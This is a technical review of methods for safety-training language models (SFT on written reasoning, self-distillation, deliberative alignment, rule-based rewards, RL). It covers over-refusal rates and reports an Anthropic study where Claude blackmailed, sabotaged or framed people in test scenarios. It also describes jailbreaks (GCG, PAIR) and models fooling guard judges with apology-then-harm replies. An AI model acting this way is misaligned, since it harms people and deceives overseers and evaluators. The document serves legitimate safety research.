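| STAR-1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Policy for the prompt's category | 1,000 examples | GPT-4o must give full marks on three criteria |
| STAR-S | The student | Safety and helpfulness rules, then hints | 6,000 prompts per round | WildGuard keeps refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones |
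| ThinkSafe | The student | A short instruction to refuse harmful prompts | Up to 40,000 examples | Llama Guard must accept the response |

A student model can't always write its own training examples. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, asked Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 requests for political manipulation. With one attempt per prompt, it failed to produce a refusal that a guard model accepted for 19.9% of the prompts. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%.

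Completing the set of refusals didn't prevent over-refusal. After training on these refusals alone, the model refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. In a separate experiment that included harmless prompts in the training data, the model refused 15.2% of the safe prompts when another model had written the answers and 5.2% when it had written them itself.

### Deliberative alignment combines the two approaches

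OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant part of its safety specification in the model's prompt, and the model writes reasoning that refers to it. A reward model, which is also given the specification, filters the responses. OpenAI then removes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.

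In the second stage, the model answers new prompts by recalling the specification from memory, and the same reward model scores its responses. This rewards the model for making good use of the reasoning about the rules that it learned in the first stage. Neither stage requires people to write examples by hand.

OpenAI contrasts this approach with Constitutional AI, which used written principles to produce training labels but didn't train the model on the text of the principles. A model trained only on labels has to infer the policy from them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website. The o1 model decodes the message, identifies the rule against helping people evade the law, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts.

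STAR-1 is in effect an open version of the first stage. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) follows both stages, using stronger reasoning models to teach weaker ones and then applying GRPO. Larger teachers wrote safer examples, but the students still behaved unsafely at times. The paper links this behaviour to the base model, which is the student before this training.

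Kim and Kumar's doubt about whether safety reasoning drives the decision applies here too. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites evidence that on easier reasoning problems, the final answer can often be detected in the model's internal state during the first few tokens. Refusing a blatant request is presumably easy, so the same may be true of refusals.

### Why copying can make a model worse at reasoning

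Safety fine-tuning can severely reduce a model's other abilities when the examples look nothing like the model's own writing. Jiang and colleagues compared SafeChain with a dataset that paired the same prompts with short, safe answers from GPT-3.5. Training on the short answers raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's share of safe responses on StrongReject from 36.4% to 95.2%, but lowered its score on the LiveCodeBench programming test from 39.3% to 14.5%. Training on SafeChain's examples, which include long reasoning, left the programming score almost unchanged at 39.6% but raised the share of safe responses to only 53.4%.

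One explanation is that SFT trains the student to copy the teacher's vocabulary, layout and way of working through a problem as well as its decisions to refuse, and that these changes also affect how the student solves mathematics problems.

*ThinkSafe* gives a mathematical reason to prefer the student's own writing. Let α be the share of the student's responses to a prompt that are safe, π<sub>ref</sub> the student's distribution of responses before training, and π<sub>ref</sub><sup>+</sup> the same distribution with the unsafe responses removed. For any distribution *r* that contains only safe responses,

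*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*r* ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) = −ln α + *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*r* ‖ π<sub>ref</sub><sup>+</sup>)

The first term is the change needed to make the student safe. The second is the extra change caused by imitating another source's responses, and it is zero only if *r* is the student's own distribution of safe responses.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, refuses politely 8% of the time and refuses curtly 2% of the time. Keeping only its refusals, in the same proportions, gives 80% polite and 20% curt, with a divergence of 2.30 from the original model. A teacher that refuses politely 20% of the time and curtly 80% is just as safe, but copying it requires a divergence of 3.13, and the additional 0.83 changes only the tone of the refusals.

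The formula gives a reason to prefer self-written data, but it doesn't guarantee that training on such data will preserve reasoning. The instruction to refuse can itself change the proportions, for example by making the student more curt. Even a small divergence on safety prompts could have a large effect on mathematics.

The experiments mostly support the explanation. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, the perplexity of its own safety data was 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1. When *ThinkSafe* trained the same model on data from a DeepSeek-distilled model of about the same size, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 percentage points, so a teacher can be a poor match without being larger than the student.

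Copying a teacher's responses can also make a safe student less safe. In the same team's tests, training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on StrongReject from 4.5% to 39.0%. SafeChain's teacher had answered only 55.3% of those requests safely. The filter removed the teacher's unsafe responses from the training data, but the student may have picked up the teacher's general tendency to help.

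### Rewriting the examples to suit the student

A developer who already has a good dataset can have the model being trained rephrase it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rephrase the reasoning and the answer in each example separately. They kept the original text if the rewrite was too long or the model commented on the task instead of doing it.

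Supervised fine-tuning on written safety reasoning was tested with three datasets: DirectRefusal, R1-ACT and STAR-1. DirectRefusal puts a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal. R1-ACT has the model work through what the request means, whether it is harmful and how to respond. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely 38.3% of the time.

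| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning ability with two of the datasets, with little or no loss of safety. It helped least with STAR-1, and every model still scored at least nine points below its starting level. Differences in wording therefore can't explain the whole decline, unless the rewrites were still quite unlike the student's normal writing.

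Training settings probably matter as well. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered this model's reasoning score by 17 points, but Wang and colleagues reported an average loss of only 1.1 points across five other models. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high and limited the model to 5,000 tokens per test question, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If a developer sees a large safety tax, a lower learning rate is worth trying before paying for new data.

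Using fewer examples may also help. Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten were enough to make the model refuse effectively. Ten examples could hardly teach a model what is harmful, so they probably activate knowledge it already has.

### Correcting the student as it writes

Even self-written examples are fixed once training starts. The student learns to continue from the words in the example, but its own response may begin differently and never include those words. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that this mismatch causes part of the safety tax.

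Their method, OPSA, uses two copies of the same model. The teacher is a frozen copy that has a safety instruction in its prompt. The student has no instruction and writes a response of its own. At each token, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to the next token, and training moves the student's towards the teacher's. For a prompt *q*, an instruction *c* and a response *y* that the student has written, the basic loss is

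*L* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>teacher</sub>(· | *c*, *q*, *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>) ‖ π<sub>student</sub>(· | *q*, *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>))

Suppose the student is starting its reply to a harmful request and can choose only "Sure" or "Sorry". If it gives "Sure" a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 10%, the divergence is about 1.15, and training strongly pushes the student towards "Sorry". Later in the response, the student and teacher might both give a comma a probability of 95%. The divergence there is zero, so training doesn't change the student's prediction.

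This concentrates training on the tokens that matter for the decision to refuse. In a test with 500 harmful prompts, the two copies differed most on the first ten tokens, especially openings such as "Sure" and "Here". Ordinary SFT weights all tokens equally, so most of its training goes to text that has little to do with that decision.

OPSA combines features of both approaches. The model trains on its own rollouts, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher gives it a target for every token instead of one reward for the whole response. The student can therefore learn even if all its rollouts are harmful. Because the teacher must be safer than the student, Fu and colleagues tested 30 instructions and chose the one that most often turned the frozen model's unsafe responses into safe ones. A second instruction encourages helpful replies to harmless prompts.

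They compared the methods on five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The safety score below is 100 minus the average of three harmful-response rates and two over-refusal rates.

| Training | Safety score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 89.7 | 67.9 |

On average, OPSA scored 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe on safety and 3.0 points higher on reasoning, and it almost eliminated the safety tax. The safety gain was largest for the weakest models. It was 8.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 0.3 for Qwen3-8B.

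The choice of instructions may explain part of the gain, because ThinkSafe's recipe includes neither the search nor the second instruction. *ThinkSafe* also tested on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B with its own simple instruction. The error rate was 28.9%, only slightly below ThinkSafe's 29.7%, while reasoning improved from 44.0% to 45.7%. Adding a penalty for drift on harmless prompts to ThinkSafe gave an error rate of 26.4% and a reasoning score of 45.5%, so a fixed dataset can come close if the training protects the student's other behaviour.

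OPSA resisted jailbreaks better than ThinkSafe on all five models when the attack forced the first words of the response, which are the part OPSA's training affects most. But it did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly revises the prompt based on the model's replies.

### Teaching reasons instead of cases

All of these methods train models on requests similar to the test requests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether safety training also carries over to different situations. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios with an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the harmful action 22% of the time.

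The team first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to be open and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored the temptation. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

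A very different dataset worked even better for its size. In it, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, but does not face one itself or take any actions.

| Training data | Size | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, right behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
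| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Models trained on the last two datasets did equally well on this test but not in a separate automated audit. Training on scenarios like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct in the audit, whereas the model trained on ethical advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

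The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each response and then revised it against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, the rate of misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no training. A developer with a limited budget should therefore improve the reasons in the examples before adding more examples.

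These results don't show that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT because it was quicker to experiment with, and they report that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. A rule-based reward could fail in the same way if all its training prompts resembled the test. More varied prompts helped reinforcement learning too. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat prompts made it reduce misconduct faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

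The experiments also differ from tests of ordinary refusals. They measured how the model acted when given an incentive to misbehave, not whether it helped a user do harm, and the reasoning was in the visible response rather than in a private trace. They involved only Anthropic's models, so developers of other models would need to test the method again.

In a further experiment, the team trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, then with SFT, and finally with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The models kept their advantage over one that had not been trained on the documents, and they continued to improve. However, Khursheed and colleagues' experiment showed that good initial training doesn't protect a model from a bad reward.

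## How the two approaches compare in tests

At least five teams have compared SFT and RL by training models with each, and they disagree about which works better. In one comparison, RL without reasoning beat SFT with reasoning. In another, the SFT model made less than a third as many errors as the RL model. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how the teams measured safety.

### What the scores measure

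A comparison needs the harmful-response rate, the over-refusal rate and some measure of the model's other abilities. Papers often combine the first two into one score, and how they combine them can determine which approach scores higher.

Mu and colleagues use F1. Their RBR model's responses were free of disallowed content 97.27% of the time, and it answered 97.01% of harmless prompts, so

F1 = 2 × 97.27 × 97.01 / (97.27 + 97.01) = 97.14

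The ordinary average is also 97.14, because the two percentages are so close. A model that refuses everything would have an average of 50 and an F1 of 0.

Chen and colleagues average four error rates, three for harmful responses and one for refusals of XSTest's safe prompts. A model that refused everything would have an average error of 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average error of 43.7% before safety training, so training it to refuse everything would greatly improve its result on this measure, even though the model would be useless.

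Mu and colleagues define their safety figure as the share of all responses that contain nothing disallowed, and 283 of the 353 prompts in their human evaluation were harmless. The published standard error of 0.9 points fits a sample of about 350 much better than one of 70, so the figure almost certainly covers all the prompts. The RBR model's error rate of 2.73% therefore means about ten unsafe responses. If all ten were replies to the 70 harmful prompts, the model failed on about 14% of those. Using that failure rate, its F1 would be about 91, level with the model trained on human safety data.

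On larger public test sets, XSTest and WildChat combined, both models also have an F1 of about 98. The RBR model answered 99.5% of the XSTest prompts and the human-data model 95.5%, but the human-data model had the higher safety score on WildChat. So the RBR model's lead in F1 depends heavily on which prompts go into the calculation.

### Why the judge should be independent

If the verifier that supplied the training reward also judges the test, the test can't reveal what the model learned to get past that verifier. Suppose the reward comes from a guard model that mistakes refusal wording for safety, the shortcut described in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026). Suppose also that the trained model learns to answer 20% of harmful prompts with an apology followed by the harmful content. If the guard model catches 30% of these responses, the measured harmful-response rate is 6%, compared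 with 18% for a judge that catches 90%.

Switching to another guard model may not help, because the new one may rely on the same shortcut. Adding a different kind of judge is safer, as Chen and colleagues did for Qwen3-8B. The table shows the average error each judge found for four of the training methods.

| Training | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-6 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on SafeChain | 29.4% | 30.1% | 28.5% |
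| Plain GRPO | 15.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 15.4% | 17.3% | 16.5% |
| SFT with ThinkSafe | 4.5% | 5.3% | 4.9% |

This check matters most for ThinkSafe, because its recipe filters the training data with Llama Guard 3, which is also the judge. The human annotators found almost the same error rate, so on this model sharing the guard did little to inflate ThinkSafe's score. The ranking of GRPO and STAR-1 depends on the judge, which suggests that differences of less than a point aren't meaningful.

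The reasoning scores also varied depending on the judge, by as much as 2.3 points for one method, even though the problems have known answers. Differences of a point or two in reasoning scores therefore mean little in this comparison.

### Written examples with and without rules

Mu and colleagues tested the contributions of SFT and rules separately on medium-sized models. They trained every version with PPO, using the helpfulness reward model. Some versions were first fine-tuned on the ideal responses the team had generated for the RBR, and some had the RBR added to their reward.

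| Safety training | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% | 89.9 | 0% |
| Written examples only | 89.2% | 95.6% | 92.3 | 0% |
| Rules only | 95.8% | 88.8% | 92.2 | 61.7% |
| Both | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 | 76.7% |

(The paper's appendix appears to have the headings for safety and over-refusal the wrong way round. The table here follows the paper's text.)

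The examples made the model moderately safer without making it refuse more. The rules made it much safer but lowered its score on harmless prompts by seven percentage points. Using both recovered most of that loss. The combined version's F1 score was about 1.8 points higher than the others', but the standard errors are 0.8 to 0.9, so this experiment alone doesn't show conclusively that combining them is better.

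The last column shows that the model wrote 56.2% of its hard refusals in the ideal style straight after SFT, but none after PPO with a reward only for helpfulness, though it was about as safe as before. RL can erase a learned behaviour that the reward does not measure, so developers who run RL after safety fine-tuning should test the model again afterwards.

The written examples in this experiment were short model answers without safety reasoning. The test also used the RBR's own propositions, although with new prompts and simple yes-or-no thresholds instead of the fitted weights. The results are therefore stronger evidence about combining the two methods than about which is better.

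### AlphaAlign against written safety reasoning

Zhang and colleagues compared AlphaAlign with SCoT, the SFT recipe that teaches a model to analyse the user's intent before answering. They also tested circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful output. The table gives attack success rates on WildGuardTest, a set of direct and disguised harmful requests. It also gives the share of harmless prompts answered in CoCoNot, a test that contrasts these prompts with similar ones a model should decline.

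| Model | Measure | Original | SCoT | Circuit breakers | AlphaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Attack success | 31.6% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 6.4% |
| | Harmless prompts answered | 88.9% | 74.9% | 87.3% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Attack success | 14.0% | 11.3% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| | Harmless prompts answered | 88.9% | 76.8% | 93.1% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success | 27.1% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
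| | Harmless prompts answered | 96.3% | 89.4% | 98.9% | 93.1% |

AlphaAlign did better than SCoT on both measures with all three models. The gap on harmless prompts was about 15 points for the two small models but only 4 points for the larger one. Zhang and colleagues say that smaller models fail to reason reliably about the contrasting prompts with SCoT. If so, AlphaAlign's advantage may shrink further with models larger than any they tested.

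The two methods also used different training data. AlphaAlign used about 3,000 harmful prompts and 3,000 ordinary ones from Dolly, while SCoT used about 10,000 harmful prompts and all of Dolly. Both added XSTest. The larger set should have helped SCoT resist attacks, but it also changed the balance between harmful and harmless prompts, which affects over-refusal. The team also checked AlphaAlign every ten steps and kept the best version, but doesn't describe doing this for SCoT. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much of the 16-point gap on Qwen2.5-3B comes from RL.

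Two of the three models answered more harmless prompts with circuit breakers, which use neither RL nor written reasoning, than with AlphaAlign. Circuit breakers were less effective against undisguised harmful requests. On StrongReject, the Qwen2.5-7B model gave harmful answers 5.8% of the time with circuit breakers, compared with 1.9% for the original model and 0% with AlphaAlign.

### The most closely matched comparison

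Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, controlled far more of these differences. They introduced TARS, the method that SEAR later used as its baseline. They began with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which doesn't reason before answering, and fine-tuned it lightly on about 3,600 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmful prompts. They then compared four kinds of further training, each with the same prompts and a similar amount of computation:

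- **SFT with reasoning.** The model copies eight responses per prompt from DeepSeek-R1, including the reasoning.
- **DPO with reasoning.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The team used the RL reward to rank eight responses per prompt and made four pairs from them.
- **RL without reasoning.** The model samples eight answers per prompt and learns from their rewards. The team also removed the reasoning from its initial fine-tuning.
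- **RL with reasoning (TARS).** The model samples eight responses per prompt, each with a reasoning trace.

The team ran each method on five training sets of 2,000 prompts, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the prompts were harmful. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests and half resembled harmful ones. Changing the mixture shows how much helpfulness each method gives up for a given gain in safety. One method is clearly better only if it is safer at the same level of over-refusal.

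On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 minus the highest moderation score, as in SEAR's reward for answers, except that the reward is 1 if that score is below 0.1. On harmless prompts, a general reward model scores the answer between 0 and 1. For models that reason, a response without the right reasoning tags gets 0. These checks are much cruder than RBR's propositions, so the experiment tests RL with automatic rewards more than detailed rules.

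The safety test applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. A classifier built for that benchmark, and not used in the reward, scored the answers. The test for over-refusal used XSTest's safe prompts, which were not in the training data.

TARS gave the best trade-off between safety and over-refusal. RL without reasoning came next, ahead of SFT, which trained the model to copy written reasoning, and DPO, which trained it on ranked examples of reasoning. TARS also did better than SFT and DPO on three tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

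### Why RL without reasoning beat SFT with it

Kim and colleagues found that SFT overfitted to its training prompts and generalised poorly. Adding more harmful prompts to the training mixture made the RL models safer but changed the SFT and DPO models very little.

One likely reason is that SFT trains a model to imitate whatever the examples contain. If DeepSeek-R1 answered some of the harmful prompts, the student learned to answer them too, and adding prompts of the same kind didn't help. RL lowers the probability of the harmful answers the model itself tends to give.

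Poor examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because two further training runs didn't produce models that resisted attacks well. In one, the team sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained on the eight with the highest reward. In the other, it trained for twice as many epochs on different harmful prompts.

The learning rate is a more serious reason to doubt the comparison. Kim and colleagues report that SFT performance depended more on this setting than on the examples or the amount of training. They also argue that low learning rates help a model generalise, and used 0.00003 for the light fine-tuning at the start. But the SFT runs in the comparison used 0.0003, ten times as high, and the extra runs used that or 0.0001. A second round of SFT at a lower rate than these might have done better, though the paper reports no such run.

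To look for a further explanation, the team projected the models' internal representations of prompts onto two dimensions and measured the gap between attack prompts and XSTest's safe prompts. The gap was widest for TARS, even though the team measured it before the model had written any reasoning. This suggests that RL changed how the model represents a request as well as how it reasons about one. But a two-dimensional projection can distort distances, so this is weak evidence.

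### One attack reverses the order

RL without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewording the request, while SFT did better against GCG, which uses the model's parameters to find a string of characters that makes the response begin with words like "Sure, here is how to".

Kim and colleagues aimed the GCG attack at the first words the model writes. In a model that doesn't reason, those words begin the answer, so a successful attack gets the harmful content straight away, but in a reasoning model they begin the reasoning. Sometimes the reasoning model wrote a harmful answer in the reasoning section, then closed it and gave a safe answer. The test scored only the text after the reasoning section, so it counted this as a successful defence.

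The team chose this target because attacking the final answer would have meant optimising through a reasoning trace that can exceed 1,000 tokens. The choice makes sense, but it probably favours reasoning models. A user who can read the trace would still see the harmful answer in it.

The next table shows how GCG affected the two reasoning methods when half of the training prompts were harmful.

| | TARS | SFT with reasoning |
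|---|---|---|
| Closed the reasoning section | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| Safe when it did | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| Safe when it didn't | 83.8% | 78.9% |

Weighting the last two rows by how often each case occurred gives overall safety rates of about 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT. TARS was safer even though the attack disrupted its format more often.

Kim and colleagues also found that the published circuit-breaker models had been trained on XSTest, which made their earlier over-refusal scores on it unreliable. The team retrained them without those prompts. The version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model then did slightly worse than the much smaller TARS model, and the one based on Mistral often refused harmless prompts by producing gibberish.

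### Self-written examples against GRPO

Chen and colleagues compare the approaches on larger models and give SFT stronger examples. The table compares ThinkSafe with plain GRPO. The harmful-response rate is the average across three benchmarks: HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful responses | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Average error | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
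| Qwen3-4B | None | 29.8% | 0.8% | 22.6% | 74.5% |
| | ThinkSafe | 5.8% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 77.2% |
| | GRPO | 33.0% | 0.8% | 24.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 26.0% | 0.4% | 19.6% | 76.1% |
| | ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 78.4% |
| | GRPO | 20.0% | 2.0% | 15.5% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | None | 57.9% | 1.2% | 43.7% | 69.2% |
| | ThinkSafe | 39.2% | 0.4% | 29.5% | 69.6% |
| | GRPO | 30.8% | 6.4% | 24.7% | 67.5% |
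| DeepSeek distilled, 8B | None | 52.0% | 0.4% | 39.1% | 67.7% |
| | ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 19.1% | 67.6% |
| | GRPO | 13.0% | 25.6% | 16.1% | 63.3% |

ThinkSafe did much better than GRPO on both Qwen3 models, while GRPO had the lower average error on both distilled models. On the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, GRPO gave half as many harmful responses as ThinkSafe but refused a quarter of the safe prompts. F1 would put ThinkSafe ahead on that model, at about 85 to GRPO's 80. On the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, GRPO leads on both average error and F1.

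After GRPO training, Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate rose from 8.3% to 32.0% on StrongReject but fell on the other two benchmarks. Nothing similar happened with the other three models, so the StrongReject figure may be unreliable.

The comparison also depends on the SFT data. On the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, SFT on STAR-1 had an average error of 13.6%, lower than both GRPO and ThinkSafe, and it refused 12.0% of the safe prompts. If each model used its best SFT recipe from the table, GRPO would beat SFT only on the 7-billion-parameter model.

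These results provide little evidence about rule-based rewards. Chen and colleagues used ArmoRM, a learned reward model, to score responses for their own method, and they don't specify the reward for the plain GRPO baseline. Their SFT results are nearly identical to those in *ThinkSafe*, so they apparently reused them and ran only the RL methods themselves.

*ThinkSafe* compares its method with GRPO on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The GRPO reward combined a guard model's safety score with a format check. Average error fell from 48.2% to 37.0% with GRPO and to 29.7% with ThinkSafe. Reasoning was slightly better with GRPO, at 45.7% compared with 44.0% for ThinkSafe. These results fit the pattern for the larger Qwen3 models, but they cover only one small model and come from ThinkSafe's own designers.

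### Combining the two

Chen and colleagues propose adding an SFT term to GRPO, with ThinkSafe's own responses as the written references. Their method therefore shows what RL can add to the same examples.

| Starting model | Average error, ThinkSafe alone | Average error, same examples within RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 29.5% | 16.3% |
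| DeepSeek distilled, 8B | 19.1% | 6.3% |

The improvement on all four models agrees with the RBR experiment, in which combining examples and rules worked best. The method also includes measures against over-refusal and uninformative rollouts, so RL alone doesn't explain the whole gain.

Running SFT and then GRPO on Qwen3-8B gave an average error of 12.5%, better than GRPO alone but much worse than ThinkSafe. The paper doesn't say which examples the SFT stage used. It also gives the same harmful-response rate, 23.24%, for both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, which looks like a copying error.

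A strong first round of SFT can make the results of RL worse. When Kim and colleagues used a higher learning rate and twice as many epochs before RL, the model reasoned about safety more confidently, but its responses varied less. It then had fewer distinct responses to learn from during RL, and the final trade-off was worse, so they recommend a light first round.

### Why the results conflict

The quality of the SFT examples probably matters most. On Qwen3-8B, average error after SFT ranged from 4.5% to 29.4% depending on the recipe, a much wider gap than that between GRPO and the typical SFT method. Kim and colleagues trained their small student on examples from DeepSeek-R1, whereas ThinkSafe's student wrote its own, so a win for RL over SFT on DeepSeek-R1's examples doesn't predict a win over SFT on self-written ones.

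The starting model affects both approaches. Before any safety training, Qwen3-8B responded safely to most of StrongReject's requests, so it could presumably write many good refusals for ThinkSafe. The distilled models gave harmful answers to 54% and 64% of the requests, which suggests that they could write fewer.

RL may have had too few safe responses to reinforce when training Qwen3-8B. The model's remaining failures were mostly on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. If it answered those requests nearly every time, most groups of rollouts would have contained no safe response. The distilled models may have refused a larger share of their difficult prompts at least occasionally, which would have given GRPO more safe responses to reinforce. Published averages can't confirm this, because they don't show how often a model refuses each prompt.

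Training settings could also explain part of GRPO's weakness. Chen and colleagues set the weight of the drift penalty to 1, while Kim and colleagues set it to 0.001. If the two implementations scale the penalty in the same way, Chen and colleagues' penalty is a thousand times as strong and would keep the model much closer to its original behaviour. A plain GRPO baseline with a weaker penalty might have been considerably safer.

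Tests with jailbreak attacks don't consistently favour either approach. Chen and colleagues also tested 300 HarmBench requests with GCG, PAIR and two similar attacks, and the average attack success rate was 6.6% for ThinkSafe (SFT) and 11.8% for GRPO (RL). But in Kim and colleagues' tests, RL did better than SFT on average across four attacks.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The table shows how well each comparison controlled the most important differences.

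| Comparison | Same training prompts | Test judge separate from training | Several mixtures of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, examples and rules | Yes | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, AlphaAlign and SCoT | No | Partly | No |
| Kim and colleagues, SFT, DPO and RL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, ThinkSafe and GRPO | Apparently | For GRPO only | No |
| *ThinkSafe*, ThinkSafe and GRPO | Yes | No | No |

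A better experiment would start both methods from the same model and use the same prompts, rules and grader. For RL, the grader would turn the rules into a reward. For SFT, the model would write several responses to each prompt with the rules in view, and the grader would choose which ones to keep. Both methods would then have the same information about what counts as a good response, so the comparison would show whether the model learns more from copying selected responses or from having its current attempts scored. A third version should train on the selected responses first and then use RL.

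A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of tuning, including of the learning rate for SFT and the drift penalty for RL. It would also run each method more than once on each of several mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. Mu and colleagues averaged their scores over five checkpoints near the end of training because results after RL vary so much, but that doesn't show how much a second run would differ.

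The test prompts should be new to both methods, and there should be enough of them to measure small differences. On XSTest, a 5% refusal rate on safe prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and the difference between refusing 1.2% and 2.0% is two prompts. Human annotators should read a sample of responses from every model, especially responses that open with an apology, without knowing how the model was trained.

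## What each pipeline costs

The approach that does better in tests may still cost too much. RL is expensive during training because the model has to write responses and something has to score them. With SFT, most of the cost comes earlier, from producing good examples for the model to copy.

The estimates below convert different kinds of cost to dollars, assuming $30 an hour for annotators, $100 an hour for researchers, $3 an hour for a graphics processor (GPU) and $1 per million tokens a grader reads. Real prices vary widely, so the estimates only give a sense of scale.

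### Which pipeline bears which cost

| Cost | RBR | AlphaAlign | SFT on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writing | Detailed policy, 21 propositions and ranking rules | None | One instruction (ThinkSafe) or eight policies (STAR-1) |
| Prompt labels | One of three response types | Harmful or benign | Harmful or benign (ThinkSafe), or a harm category (STAR-1) |
| New human ratings | 518 responses | None | None |
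| Responses written before training | Four per prompt | None | Usually one per prompt |
| Filtering | Grader, moderation model and quality filters | None | Guard model or GPT-4o |
| Rollouts | Yes | Eight per prompt | None |
| Scoring during training | 13 to 18 grader calls per response, plus a reward model | Phrase search, plus a reward model on benign prompts | None |
| Evaluation | Standard tests, plus grader accuracy | Standard tests, plus regular checks during the run | Standard tests |
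| Change of policy | Edit rules, refit weights, rerun RL | Relabel prompts, rerun RL | Regenerate examples, retrain |

AlphaAlign's requirements look small in the table partly because other people had already done much of the work. Zhang and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from about 35,000 that the SCoT team had used. Their helpfulness scores came from a published reward model built on Llama 3. The smallest Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters, so this reward model was larger than any model they trained. PPO also uses a value model, which requires more compute.

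A company starting with no data would save only a small share of its total labelling by using RBR. In Mu and colleagues' human-data baseline, safety examples made up about 3% of the SFT data and 1% of the reward model's data. The rest was helpfulness data, which the RBR pipeline also needed.

Deliberative alignment pays for both SFT and RL, a pipeline that Wang and colleagues call expensive.

### Human labels

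The human-data baseline used about 6,750 prompts with four rated responses each, or about 27,000 ratings. For RBR, the researchers labelled 518 responses, about a fiftieth as many.

That ratio overstates the saving, because the researchers had to decide whether each of several propositions was true of a response. If they judged only the propositions that the reward uses for each response type, they made

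268 × 13 + 132 × 15 + 118 × 18 = 7,588 judgements.

The three terms are for comply, hard-refusal and soft-refusal prompts. The next table estimates the cost of both sets of labels.

| | Human-data baseline | RBR |
|---|---|---|
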